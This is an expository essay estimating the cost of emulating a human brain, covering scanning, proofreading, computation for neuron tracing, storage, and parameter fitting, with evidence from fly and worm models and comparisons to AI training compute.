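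Text also leaves a lot out. Few people write down how they keep their balance or how they know a colleague is upset, and a patient's notes do not contain everything an experienced nurse notices. A machine trained on the results of human learning also does not automatically acquire the brain's way of learning. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 5,000 lifetimes of reading at Cotra's rate. An emulation might have an advantage in both respects, since it would copy skills the original never put into words and, if it was not frozen, the ability to learn from a few examples.

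### What current models show about the anchors

Models trained with a tiny fraction of evolution's computation can write working software and answer graduate-level science questions, so useful general-purpose AI doesn't have to repeat anything close to the whole of evolution. This doesn't test the evolution anchor as an upper limit, because success with less computation is compatible with any higher limit.

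The lifetime anchor has fared better than its 5 percent weight suggests, at least in its adjusted form. According to Epoch AI's summary, Cotra expected training methods to double in efficiency every two to three years. At that rate, Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025 was equivalent to roughly 1.6 to 2.8 × 10^27 FLOP with 2020 methods, within about a factor of six of her 10^28 median. If models of about this size prove transformative, the lifetime anchor will have been the closest of her estimates.

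People still dispute whether they will. Cotra had in mind a model that could make the world economy grow ten times faster, and no model has done so. But economic effects can lag behind a model's abilities, because firms take time to adopt new tools. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander writes that her report was right about the gains from larger training runs, but that its central forecast of human-level AI in the 2050s "no longer seems plausible".

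Current models do not settle the argument about learning, because nobody has trained a comparable model without human text. The text may have replaced a large part of what evolution and culture had to discover. If so, the low cost of present models is weak evidence of what it would take to learn the same things from scratch. This matters to the comparison with emulation only for the skills and quick learning that the text does not provide. A company choosing between the two routes can use the text for free or nearly so, and would have to pay for extra training only to get the rest.

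## What scanning and reconstructing a human brain costs

The first part of an emulation's fixed cost is the scan, which has to record every neuron and the synapses between them. A synapse is 200 to 800 nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre) across, and the thinnest axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's signals to other cells, are about 50 nm thick. To trace these axons, researchers usually want voxels (three-dimensional pixels) 10 to 20 nm on each side. A human brain is about 1,200 cubic centimetres in volume, so a scan with 10 nm voxels would produce about 1.2 × 10^21 of them.

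### From a living brain to a wiring diagram

Scanning kills the subject. Technicians pump preserving chemicals through the brain as the animal dies, then remove the brain and cut it into slabs about a millimetre thick. For electron microscopy, they stain the tissue with heavy metals such as osmium, which make the cell membranes visible, and cut it again into sections 30 to 100 nm thick. At 30 nm, a human brain would yield about 40,000 square metres of sections. Some machines avoid handling loose sections by photographing the face of a block, shaving off a thin layer with a diamond knife or an ion beam, and photographing the new face.

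A computer then has to line up the images. At 20 nm per image, an axon one millimetre long spans 50,000 of them. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the best software has cut genuine misalignments to 0.06 percent of neighbouring image pairs. That is still 30 misalignments per millimetre, though each one need not affect every axon in the image.

Next, a neural network assigns voxels to cells and traces each cell from image to image. Other networks learn to recognise synapses from examples that people have marked. Both make mistakes. A split error breaks one neuron into pieces, and a merge error joins two separate neurons. Human proofreaders look for and correct these errors, and in mammals this has been by far the most expensive step.

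### Electron microscopes and expanded tissue

An ordinary light microscope can't separate two points less than about 250 nm apart, so it is too coarse for tracing axons. Electron microscopes resolve far finer detail, but they are slow and expensive. The fastest ones split their beam into 91 smaller beams that scan side by side. In short bursts they record up to 3.6 billion voxels a second, but sample changes and downtime reduce the average to 100–200 million.

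Expansion microscopy enlarges the tissue instead of improving the microscope. Technicians embed the tissue in a gel similar to the absorbent material in nappies, break down the proteins that hold the tissue together, and add water. The gel swells evenly in every direction and carries the labelled parts of the cells with it. After a 16-fold expansion, two points that were 20 nm apart are 320 nm apart, which is far enough for a light microscope to resolve them.

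Tavakoli and colleagues showed in 2025 that light microscopy is enough to trace neurons densely. Their method, LICONN, expands the tissue several times over and stains all of its protein. In *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue*, they traced and proofread all the neuronal structures in a block of hippocampus measuring 85 by 69 by 14 micrometres. A human brain has about 14 billion times the volume of that block.

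| | Multi-beam electron microscopy | Expansion microscopy (LICONN) |
|---|---|---|
| Detail | 10 nm voxels or finer; depth depends on section thickness | About 20 nm sideways and 50 nm in depth |
| Average speed | 100 to 200 million voxels a second | About 17 million voxels a second |
| Molecular information | Very little; the images are grey | Antibodies can mark chosen proteins in the same tissue |
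| Price of one microscope | $0.5 to $10 million, plus about as much for maintenance over three to five years | A few hundred thousand dollars for a standard instrument |

LICONN's voxels are larger, so the difference in speed is smaller when measured by volume. In a year of continuous work, an electron microscope at the top rate would image about 6.3 cubic millimetres and LICONN about 1.35. The electron microscope is therefore about five times as fast, but it can easily cost more than five times as much. Expansion also has the advantage of providing molecular information, which the builders will need to fit the model.

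*Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024) compares the two approaches for whole mammalian brains and recommends pursuing more than one. X-rays, a third possibility, can image volumes of several cubic millimetres at a resolution close to 30 nm, generally without destroying the tissue. But this usually requires a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator with a long queue of users.

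### What researchers have paid so far

Researchers traced the first connectome, that of the worm *C. elegans*, by hand and published it in 1986. It cost an estimated $5 million, or about $16,500 for each of the worm's roughly 300 neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that recent projects on larval zebrafish cost roughly $100 per neuron. At that price, mapping a human brain with 86 billion neurons would cost $8.6 trillion.

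The price per neuron also depends on the animal. According to Schons, a proofreader needs 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit fly neuron but 40 hours or more for a large mouse neuron, which has many branches. At $10 an hour, a typical wage for outsourced proofreading, the mouse neuron costs at least $400. Customers of a commercial service may pay $500 to $1,000.

As a result, researchers have imaged much more mammalian brain tissue than they have proofread. The MICrONS project, a large American collaboration, imaged a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex containing about 100,000 neurons. By 2025, proofreaders had finished about 1,700 of them. In a sample of human cortex known as H01, they had finished about 100 of 16,000. Expert reviewers spent over three and a half hours on each neuron in the human sample. At that rate, proofreading all the neurons in a human brain would take 300 billion hours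 and cost $3 trillion at $10 an hour.

Schons summarises a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British medical research charity, for scanning and reconstructing a whole mouse brain. The project could take 17 years. Imaging would take 20 electron microscopes about five years and cost $200 to $300 million. Human proofreading would cost another $7 to $21 billion, or $100 to $300 for each of the mouse's 70 million neurons. This is less than the $400 for a large cortical neuron, but most mouse neurons are in the cerebellum, and many of those are small.

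### Fewer errors for people to correct

In 2025, researchers at Google released PATHFINDER, a system that corrects many tracing errors automatically. It generates many possible ways to join the fragments produced by a tracing network. A second network, trained on thousands of neurons that people had checked, assesses whether each proposed cell has a plausible shape. The system can reject, for example, a join that would give a neuron two cell bodies or an impossible bend.

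Zanichelli and colleagues report that PATHFINDER made proofreading 84 times as fast on high-quality images of mouse brain. Schons gives the new speed as 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour, which implies an old speed of 800. If these are hours of human work, proofreading a 500-cubic-millimetre mouse brain at the old speed would take 625 million hours and cost $6.3 billion at $10 an hour, which is close to the bottom of Wellcome's range. At the new speed, it would take 7.4 million hours and cost $74 million.

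Proofreading a human brain would still cost about $180 billion. At 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour, 1,200 cubic centimetres would take 18 billion hours, or a year of full-time work for nine million people. The cost would have to fall another 180-fold to reach $1 billion. PATHFINDER's result also comes from a preprint, and it was obtained with unusually good images, so it may not hold for expanded tissue or human neurons.

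Protein barcodes are another way to work out which pieces of axon come from the same neuron. Viruses carry genes for a set of marker proteins into the brain, and each neuron makes its own random combination. Coloured antibodies then show which markers a piece of axon contains. Two pieces with the same combination probably belong to the same neuron, even if the tissue between them is missing. E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, is developing the method for whole mouse brains.

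With 25 markers, each present or absent, there are 2^25 possible barcodes, or about 34 million. On average, about 2,400 neurons in a human brain would share each barcode. Most of these would be far apart, so their positions would usually distinguish them. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that about 10 million neurons, roughly one in 8,000, would share a barcode with a neuron they are connected to.

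But this assumes that every neuron gets a readable barcode. One of the better viruses for injection into the bloodstream reaches only 5 to 20 percent of the brain's cells. The markers can also fade along an axon, so its far end seems to belong to a different cell. Neurons have to be alive to make these proteins, so a person who wanted a barcoded scan would first need gene therapy on their whole brain.

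Imaging has also improved. Eon claims on its web page *Brain emulation so humans can flourish in a world with superintelligence* that its microscopes have imaged 1.81 cubic millimetres of mouse brain with 16 nm voxels, at a hundredth of the usual cost. It gives its speed as a cubic millimetre a month, or about 93 million voxels a second, which is slightly slower than one multi-beam electron microscope. Imaging a whole mouse brain at that speed would take about 40 years. Eon's figures cover imaging, not reconstruction.

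### Imaging a whole human brain

The memo that put the cost of running an emulation at $40,000 an hour also estimates that imaging a human brain would cost roughly $100 billion with electron microscopes and $4 billion with an improved form of expansion microscopy.

The electron microscope estimate starts from a calculation by Zanichelli and colleagues that 20 machines would need about four years to scan a mouse brain. Nobody has done this scan, although the memo describes it as completed. The arithmetic is correct. Twenty machines running for four years is 80 microscope-years, and a human brain, which is 2,400 times as large, would take about 190,000.

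The price per machine is less certain. If each microscope lasts four years, the scan needs about 48,000 of them. At $1 to $20 million each, including maintenance, they would cost $48 to $960 billion. The memo's $100 billion works out at only about $2 million per machine. Multiplying Wellcome's total estimate for the mouse by 2,400 gives $480 to $720 billion, or $10 to $15 million per machine. An order for 48,000 microscopes would surely lower the price, since only a handful of laboratories now own more than one or two, but $100 billion would be enough only if the price fell a long way.

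The memo's expansion estimate starts from LICONN, which imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours. At that rate, one microscope would need 900,000 years to image a human brain. The estimate assumes that engineers combine LICONN's tissue preparation with a faster microscope design called ExA-SPIM, which sweeps a thin sheet of light through the sample and records voxels 56 times as fast. That would reduce the imaging time to 16,000 microscope-years. At $250,000 each, 16,000 microscopes would cost $4 billion and finish the scan in a year.

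Nobody has built this combination. Existing ExA-SPIM microscopes don't resolve enough detail to trace every neuron, and one that did might be slower. Each round of staining would also need its own round of imaging, so three rounds could triple the microscope time.

The memo also contains lower totals. The total in one appendix is $1 to $2 billion plus consumables, because it is based on component costs of $50,000 to $100,000 per microscope rather than the price of a finished instrument. The total in another passage is about $1 billion, spread over three to five years. This is consistent with $4 billion for a one-year scan, because a four-year scan needs only 4,000 microscopes.

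The same appendix contains two errors, neither of which affects the total of 16,000 microscope-years. First, it gives the size of an expanded cubic millimetre as 16 centimetres on a side, but a 16-fold expansion makes it 1.6 centimetres. The 6,500 blocks in preparation at any one time would therefore fill about 27 litres, not 25 to 30 cubic metres. Second, it allows 6.5 hours to image each cubic millimetre, but LICONN took that long to image a thousandth of one. The faster microscope would need nearly five days per cubic millimetre.

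The staffing estimate may be a more serious problem. The memo allows for 1,000 to 2,000 people to prepare 1.2 million blocks in a year, and assumes they can expand a whole cubic millimetre at once. Zanichelli and colleagues describe protocols for sections 50 to 70 micrometres thick, so each block would become 14 to 20 sections. If each section took as much handling as the memo allows for a block, the laboratory would need 15,000 people or more. Wider sections or robots could reduce that number.

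Schons's estimates are much less optimistic than the memo's. In his essay, he puts the first human connectome at about $100 billion and later ones at tens of billions, even if software does nearly all the proofreading. He multiplied his estimates for a mouse by 1,000, assuming current prices for microscopes and storage. His team has turned its cost model into an interactive calculator called the Brain Emulation Guesstimator.

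The mouse shows why the two estimates are so far apart. On the memo's assumptions, scanning a mouse brain takes less than seven microscope-years, or under $2 million worth of microscopes. Schons expects even a repeat mouse connectome to cost tens of millions of dollars. If he is right, microscopes are a small part of the cost, and the memo's $4 billion leaves out most of the other costs.

Schons's essay isn't entirely consistent either, since it budgets tens of billions for the whole of the first human emulation, which is less than its figure for the connectome alone. The lower budget is for the late 2040s, so he may be assuming cheaper equipment. He says the true cost could easily be ten times as high.

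### The computation needed to trace the neurons

Tracing the neurons takes a great deal of computation, which one can estimate as

total FLOP = (brain volume / voxel volume) × FLOP per voxel

The first factor is about 10^21 with 10 nm voxels. It is inversely proportional to the cube of the voxel's width, so 20 nm voxels would reduce it eightfold. The second factor depends on the tracing method.

Flood-filling networks are the best-known method for difficult tissue. The network starts from a point inside one neuron and marks the nearby voxels that belong to it. It then moves to the edge of the marked region and repeats the process, using its earlier marks as input. In *High-Precision Automated Reconstruction of Neurons with Flood-Filling Networks*, Januszewski and colleagues report that the network traced a zebra finch's neurons for an average of 1.1 millimetres between errors. This was about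 ten times as far as earlier methods, but it took much more computation because the network processes the same tissue many times.

Another kind of network needs less computation. It processes all the neurons in a block together and predicts, for each voxel, whether its neighbours belong to the same cell. *Local shape descriptors for neuron segmentation* improves this method by training the network to predict ten more numbers for each voxel, which describe the size, position and shape of the piece of neuron around it. To predict them, the network has to use information from the whole piece and not only the nearest membrane, which helps where the membrane is faint.

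On zebra finch tissue, the most compute-intensive version of the shape-descriptor network needed about a hundredth of the FLOP of a flood-filling network and scored about the same overall, but it merged separate neurons more often. Saving computation this way could therefore mean more work for proofreaders, and proofreading currently costs far more than computation.

The number of FLOP per voxel depends on the size of the network. As a rough example, suppose a network has 20 layers, and each layer computes 32 new numbers for every voxel from the 32 numbers at that voxel and at each of its 26 neighbours. A layer then needs 27 × 32 × 32 multiplications and about as many additions per voxel, or about 55,000 FLOP, and one pass through the network takes about a million. If a flood-filling network of this size covers each voxel 50 times, it uses about 5 × 10^7 FLOP per voxel. A method that needs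 a hundredth of the computation uses 5 × 10^5.

| Method | FLOP per voxel (illustrative) | Total for 10^21 voxels | Cost on H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood-filling network | 5 × 10^7 | 5 × 10^28 FLOP | About $70 billion |
| Shape-descriptor network | 5 × 10^5 | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | About $700 million |

The costs assume that each chip costs $2 per hour and runs at 40 percent of its peak speed for dense multiplication, which this kind of network can use. Only the hundredfold ratio between the methods comes from an experiment, and the totals could be wrong by a factor of ten or more in either direction. On these numbers, tracing one person's neurons with the cheaper method would take about as much computation as training Grok 4, which would use up much of the computation that copying a brain is supposed to save. A coarse-to-fine approach, which traces large structures at low resolution first,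 has made flood-filling networks about five times faster.

The largest computers can already trace brain samples of about a cubic millimetre, or are close to it. According to Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *AI-Guided Brain Mapping*, researchers have traced 10^12 voxels on up to 1,024 nodes of Aurora, an American supercomputer, and expected to trace 10^15 soon, which is a cubic millimetre at a resolution of 10 nm. A human brain is about a million times larger than that. A computer running continuously at 10^18 FLOP/s would need 16 years to trace one using the method in the example that needs less computation, and 1,600 years using the flood-filling network.

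### Storing the images

At two bytes per voxel, a greyscale image of a human brain at 10 nm resolution takes up 2.4 × 10^21 bytes, or 2.4 zettabytes. That is about 15 percent of the world's estimated storage capacity in 2025. An image in 30 colours, for barcodes or other markers, would take up 30 times as much space and exceed the world's total capacity.

Zanichelli and colleagues cite a compression method that shrinks such images 128-fold and still allows a computer to trace the neurons accurately. The grey image would then need about 19 exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). Storing that in the cloud at $20 per terabyte per month would cost about $4.5 billion a year. The memo assumes only 10 exabytes and estimates $2.4 billion a year for cloud storage, or $100 million to $500 million to buy the hardware. Backups could double or triple any of these figures.

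Finishing the grey image in a year would also require moving 600 terabits of data a second off the microscopes, or about 5 terabits after compression. Google has reported network speeds of up to 13,000 terabits a second inside its data centres, so the network is unlikely to be the main obstacle if the computers are next to the microscopes.

The finished wiring diagram takes up only a few petabytes, less than a thousandth of the space the compressed images need. Deleting the images afterwards would save most of the storage cost, but then nobody could check them to correct a tracing error or look for a detail that had seemed unimportant.

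### What each further person would cost

Later projects could reuse the first one's microscope designs, staining protocols, barcode genes and trained tracing networks. The neurons that people correct can also be used to train better networks, so each proofread brain should make the next one cheaper. Schons expects a first mouse connectome to cost hundreds of millions of dollars and another one tens of millions, mainly because the microscopes would already be in place.

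Scanning one human brain with electron microscopes would take 190,000 microscope-years. That would wear out 48,000 microscopes, so scanning the next person would require a new set. If the expansion microscopes in the memo's plan finish a brain in a year and last three to five years, each set could scan three to five people.

Preparation, imaging, tracing, storage and proofreading recur for every person. For the expansion method, they come to roughly the following amounts per brain:

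| Cost for each further brain | Estimate | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Microscopes | $0.8 to $1.3 billion | 16,000 at $250,000, shared by three to five people |
| Laboratory staff | $0.1 to $0.2 billion | 1,000 to 2,000 people at $100,000 a year |
| Tracing | About $0.7 billion | The cheaper method in the example |
| Storage for a year | $0.1 to $4.5 billion | 10 to 19 exabytes, without backups |
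| Proofreading | About $180 billion | PATHFINDER's speed and $10 an hour |

Proofreading accounts for more than 90% of the total. If software or barcodes removed the need for it, another brain would cost about $2 to $7 billion plus chemicals and maintenance. This estimate is well below the tens of billions that Schons expects, and it assumes a microscope that does not exist. If people still had to do even 5% of the proofreading that PATHFINDER leaves to them, that would add $9 billion.

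Copies of an emulation need no new scan, but an employer who wants a lawyer, a surgeon and an engineer has to pay for three scans.

### A brain that can be scanned only once

A developer whose training run fails loses time and money but can try again with the same data. Builders who scan a brain and later discover that they needed a different stain or a finer resolution may have nothing left to scan. If each scan cost $5 billion and half produced a usable result, the builders would spend an average of $10 billion per success. The people whose scans failed would be dead, and the builders could not recover those people's particular skills by scanning someone else.

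A machine that shaves a block as it photographs it destroys each layer, but technicians can image and stain loose sections again if they are kept on a wafer or tape. They can also stain expanded tissue several times. However, new stains only help if the first preparation preserved the molecules they target, and storing 40,000 square metres of sections for years would add to the cost.

Builders would therefore want to practise on animals. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health launched a programme that aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to prepare for a whole one by 2033. Scanning ten whole mouse brains, at tens of millions of dollars each, would cost less than a tenth of most estimates for one human scan. Builders could use them to test the stains, the tracing and the fitted model, but some problems appear only in larger brains. For instance, cutting smooth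 slabs a millimetre thick becomes harder as the brain gets bigger.

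## What must still be learned after the scan

A finished connectome shows which neurons connect to which, but it doesn't supply most of the numbers the model needs. Each neuron has its own firing threshold, rate of charge loss and mix of ion channels. Each synapse is excitatory or inhibitory and has its own strength and time course. Electron microscope images show few of these properties directly. The builders have to measure the missing values in living tissue, infer them from features visible in the scan, or adjust them until the model behaves like the brain. This adjustment, called fitting, is a form of training.

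Zanichelli and colleagues call fitting "critical and potentially resource-intensive". The computation it takes depends on the number of parameters, the amount of data and the algorithm. Their figure of 10^19 FLOP/s for a human brain excludes this computation.

If the model's equations are smooth enough, builders can fit its parameters to recordings by gradient descent. Training a language model on a piece of text takes about three times as much computation as running it on that text. As a rough estimate, at the same ratio, fitting the detailed human model to one hour of brain activity would take about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP per pass. A thousand passes would take 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, nearly a third of what xAI used to train Grok 4. Nobody knows how many passes or how many hours of activity the fitting would need. Builders could reduce the total by fitting regions separately or by skipping the updates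 of idle synapses.

### One fitted number for a fly's brain

The Berkeley model of the fruit fly's brain, which reproduced feeding and grooming, needed little fitting. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) simulated 127,400 integrate-and-fire neurons with one free parameter, the amount by which a single synapse shifts the voltage of the receiving neuron. They multiplied this parameter by the number of synapses in each connection to get its strength, which was positive for excitation and negative for inhibition. They set the parameter so that a strong sugar signal made one motor neuron, which lifts the fly's proboscis (its feeding tube), fire at about 80 percent of its maximum rate.

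To check that the wiring mattered, they shuffled the connection strengths at random. The sugar signal activated the motor neuron in every simulation with the real strengths, but in only 1 of 100 with shuffled ones.

They also activated 106 types of neuron one at a time, in the model and then, using light, in living flies. The model predicted that 11 types would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 of them did. It predicted that the other 95 would have no effect, but 4 of them had one. Overall, 101 of the 106 predictions, or 95 percent, were correct. But only 14 types had the effect, so predicting "no effect" every time would have been 87 percent accurate. The model's accuracy on positive predictions, 10 out of 11, is more impressive.

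The model's errors show what a single parameter leaves out. Neurons in the model stay silent until a signal reaches them, so an inhibitory neuron activated on its own has no activity to suppress. This may be why the model is wrong about Phantom, an inhibitory cell type. Another cell type, Usnea, drives feeding in real flies but not in the model. When the researchers disabled a gene that Usnea cells need to make neuropeptides (small signalling proteins), the flies behaved as they do when Usnea is silent. Usnea probably works through chemical signals that the wiring diagram does not record.

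The model also needed more neuroscience than its single parameter suggests. Shiu and colleagues took the other electrical values from earlier experiments and models, and each neuron's transmitter from earlier predictions. Nobody has done the equivalent work for a human brain.

The strongest sugar signal activated only 455 neurons, less than 0.4 percent of the total, so the feeding tests reveal little about the rest of the brain. Shiu and colleagues warn that the model's absolute firing rates are unlikely to be accurate. Zanichelli and colleagues report that 91 percent of its 164 predictions were accurate, but Shiu is one of that report's five authors. At least one member of the fly team has since moved to Eon, the company that advertises cheaper imaging of mouse brains. Tests by outside groups would therefore be stronger evidence of the model's accuracy.

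### A fly's visual system trained on film

Another fly model needed more fitting because it had to perform a task. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) modelled 45,669 neurons of 64 types in the part of the fly's brain that processes what one eye sees. They took the wiring from electron microscopy and left the electrical properties open. The strength of the connection between two neurons was

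sign × strength per synapse × number of synapses

The number of synapses came from the scan and the sign from data on gene activity. The strength per synapse was a free parameter, shared by all pairs of neurons with the same two cell types. Each cell type also had two parameters of its own, a resting voltage and a time constant, which sets how quickly the neuron responds.

This left 734 free parameters. Without the wiring, the team would have had to estimate well over a million.

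The researchers used gradient descent to find the 734 values, training the model to estimate how fast, and in which direction, each part of the picture was moving in clips from an animated film. A second small network converted the neurons' activity into an estimate. It received the activity from only one moment at a time, so it could not detect motion on its own.

The team trained its models without recordings of neural activity, so it could test them against such recordings. It trained 50 models from different starting points and compared the best ten with measurements from 26 earlier studies. Some visual neurons respond mainly when a spot gets brighter and others when it gets darker. Together, the ten models predicted the right preference for all 32 cell types in which researchers had measured it. They also identified the neurons that detect the direction of motion.

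Lappalainen and colleagues then removed parts of the method and found that both the measurements and the training were necessary. Models with the right wiring but random parameters still predicted the preference for light or dark well, but predicted direction badly. Trained models given only which cell types connect to each other, without the detailed wiring between neurons, also did poorly.

The result supports the case for copying, because knowing the wiring cut the number of parameters the team had to find by more than 99.9 percent. But the fly's eye is unusually easy to model this way. Its circuitry repeats in hundreds of nearly identical columns, so the researchers could assemble one local map and copy it 721 times. They also knew what the circuit was for, which let them choose a training task, and nobody could do that for each part of a human cortex.

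Sharing parameters between neurons of the same type would matter even more in a human brain. If it had 1,000 cell types, there would be at most a million type-to-type strengths to find, compared with 170 trillion synapses. But those shared strengths could not store what one person has learned, which would have to come from the number and size of the synapses in that person's scan.

### Why watching a brain is not enough

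The 50 fly models reached similar scores with different parameters, so the wiring and the task did not determine them uniquely. Recordings of brain activity narrow the possibilities but often leave several. If neurons A and B always fire together, A may drive B, B may drive A, or a third neuron may drive both. All three explanations fit the recording, but only the first predicts that silencing A would affect B.

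Experimenters can address this by stimulating A and checking whether B responds. With glass electrodes attached to both cells, they can measure the effect very precisely, but only for a few cells at a time. With optogenetics, they insert genes for light-sensitive proteins into neurons and then switch chosen neurons on or off with light. Zanichelli and colleagues report that such experiments need much less data than passive recordings to fit a neuron's response.

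A connectome can guide these experiments. In *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* (2024), Pospisil and colleagues propose measuring how strongly each neuron in a fly's brain affects the others. The brain has about 140,000 neurons, which makes about 20 billion ordered pairs, too many to test. But only about 0.01 percent of the pairs are connected by a synapse. If neurons with no synapse between them have little direct effect on each other, about two million pairs remain to be tested.

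Their analysis of the wiring also suggests that the fly's activity divides into small circuits that hardly affect one another. If so, builders could fit each circuit separately, which would make the task much easier. But other researchers have found short paths between almost any two neurons in the fly, and only experiments on living flies can show how far signals travel along them.

Measuring every connection this way would be infeasible in a human. Measuring 170 trillion connections would take more than five years even at a million a second, and no instrument comes close to that speed. Researchers record from single neurons in people only during medical treatment and in tiny parts of the brain. Optogenetics would also require gene therapy before the scan. The builders would instead have to measure samples of each kind of neuron and synapse, mostly in other people's tissue or in animals,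 and infer the rest.

Some evidence suggests that they could. Holler and colleagues recorded from connected neurons in slices of mouse cortex, then examined the same synapses with an electron microscope. Larger synapses were reliably stronger. A scan that measures synapse size might therefore recover much of what a brain has learned without any recordings of that brain's activity. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend extending this approach by learning how structure and molecules predict function in small animals, then applying the result to mammals. Some of the fitting may also carry over between individuals, as it did in the model of mouse visual cortex.

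### Four decades with the worm's wiring

The worm *C. elegans* is the usual example of how far a connectome can be from an emulation. Researchers have had the wiring diagram of its 300 or so neurons since 1986, but nobody has built a faithful emulation of them.

OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, tried to model the whole worm, from its ion channels to its movements. Measurements existed for only a few of the worm's ion channels, so the project had to borrow values from other species. The simulated neurons could drive the simulated body, but the body did not send sensory signals back to them.

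BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, closed that loop with 136 detailed neurons, a body with 96 muscles and a simulated environment. The team checked its models of five neurons against electrical recordings and used those models to set the parameters of the others. They then adjusted the synapses until the correlations between neurons resembled those in recordings of real worms. The simulated worm moves towards food in a realistic zigzag but does little else. It has fewer than half of a real worm's neurons, and its synapses do not change with experience.

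Progress has been slow partly because synapses carry only some of the worm's signals. Randi and colleagues activated neurons one at a time with light, watched how the others responded, and tested 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often took routes that could not be predicted from the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that act at a distance. The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides, and Zanichelli and colleagues know of no simulation that includes them.

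Learning the worm's behaviour from recordings alone would take far more data. Simeon and colleagues trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, without using the connectome. The networks could predict neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. Doubling the data divided the error by 1.57. On that trend, predicting about two minutes would take 30 times as much data, or roughly 8,400 worms. This estimate is rough, because elsewhere in their report Zanichelli and colleagues cite the same study as showing that almost ten times as much data would be needed. Using the connectome as well should reduce the amount of data needed.

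The worm may also be harder to emulate than its size suggests. Most of its neurons send graded signals instead of spikes, and it relies heavily on signals that travel outside synapses, so the failures to emulate it may not carry over fully to mammals. The early projects also lacked necessary tools, since researchers first used optogenetics in worms only in 2005, and nobody has funded a large coordinated programme. Still, a worm costs almost nothing to keep, and an ordinary computer can run a model of it. A human project would face the same gaps in knowledge with 86 billion neurons instead of 300.

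### The rules by which synapses change

The missing values discussed so far concern how a brain responds over a few seconds. A person also learns, and the rules for learning are much less certain.

| Process | How long it takes | In the detailed estimate of 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s? |
|---|---|---|
| A neuron responds to its inputs | Milliseconds | Yes |
| A synapse strengthens or weakens briefly after use | Up to seconds | Yes |
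| A synapse changes strength lastingly | Minutes to days | No |
| Synapses grow and disappear | Days to weeks | No |

The standard starting point for lasting change is Hebb's idea that a synapse strengthens when the neurons on both sides of it are active together. A more exact version, spike-timing-dependent plasticity, uses the interval Δt between a spike in the sending neuron and a spike in the receiving one. In its simplest form, the change in the synapse's strength w is

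Δw = A₁ × e^(−Δt/τ₁) if the sender fires first

Δw = −A₂ × e^(−Δt/τ₂) if the receiver fires first

Here Δt is always positive. A₁ and A₂ set the size of the change, and τ₁ and τ₂, usually tens of milliseconds, set how quickly the effect fades as the interval grows. If the sender fires just before the receiver, it probably helped to cause the spike, and the synapse gets stronger. If the order is reversed, the synapse gets weaker.

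This rule takes little computation, but it fails to predict what happens when neurons fire in rapid bursts. Researchers have therefore added interactions between several spikes or simulated the calcium that enters the synapse, and each addition brings more parameters. They have tested these rules mainly with artificial patterns of stimulation in the laboratory, and nobody knows how well the rules work for ordinary brain activity.

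Photographing every synapse in a region would destroy the tissue, so researchers could not photograph the same synapses before and after an animal learns something.

According to the memo with the $40,000-an-hour estimate for running an emulation, the rules also depend on chemistry that simple equations omit. Sleep loss disrupts the protein production that helps make memories last. Benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, make it harder to form new memories, and common antidepressants change emotional responses. Slightly wrong rules might therefore affect an emulation like a drug taken permanently, so that it starts as a recognisable copy of the person and then drifts.

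### What a frozen emulation could do

A frozen emulation avoids this problem by leaving out lasting change. It keeps what the original had learned but cannot learn more. It could still hold a sentence in mind through ongoing activity and brief changes at synapses. According to the memo, it should behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but not for longer.

Freezing an emulation would limit its usefulness. A frozen lawyer might answer a short question well but lose track of a negotiation by the afternoon. She could keep notes and reread them, much as a language model rereads the text of a conversation, and her employer could restart her from the same saved state for each task. People with severe amnesia manage some things with notes, but many of them can still pick up new habits, which a frozen emulation could not do.

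She would also have trouble with her new body. People's movements suit the length and weight of their limbs, and a simulated body would differ from the original. Zanichelli and colleagues describe the view that a simple, generic body would be good enough, which assumes that the emulation can adapt to it. Builders who freeze the synapses may have to spend more on reproducing the original body.

The memo estimates that simulating lasting change would multiply the computation needed to run the emulation by 1.5 to 3. The simplest timing rule adds very little, because it acts only when neurons fire. At one signal per synapse per second and 100 FLOP per signal, it takes 1.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s, about 0.1% of the detailed model's total. Tracking calcium at every synapse could double or triple the computation. If the calcium needs updating 1,000 times a second instead of 100, the factor rises to about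 five.

Allowing lasting changes in the synapses also doubles the memory needed, because each synapse takes 32 bytes instead of 16 to store its recent history as well as its present state. The memo's $40,000 an hour already includes this extra memory, so keeping the synapses fixed would save about half of the running cost.

### What measuring the rules would cost

To find the rules, researchers need many examples that each record a neuron's type, its state, the inputs it receives and how it has changed some time later. The memo estimates the cost of collecting these examples from human neurons grown from stem cells.

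A machine puts neurons into plates that have hundreds of tiny wells, where they mature for one to three months. The researchers then stimulate a neuron, wait minutes or hours, preserve it with chemicals, and measure its molecules under a microscope. Preserving a neuron kills it, so each one can be measured at only one moment. The memo estimates that each measurement costs $30 to $100, plus equipment.

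| Measurements | Microscopes | Cost of a one-year programme |
|---|---|---|
| 10^4 | 1 | About $5 million |
| 10^6 | 60 | About $100 million |
| 10^7 | 600 | $0.5 to $1 billion |
| 10^8 | 6,000 | $5 to $10 billion |
| 10^10 | 600,000 | $0.5 to $1 trillion |

These figures come from an appendix that Claude wrote without citing any published prices. The arithmetic is consistent, since a microscope that takes half an hour per measurement can make about 17,000 a year.

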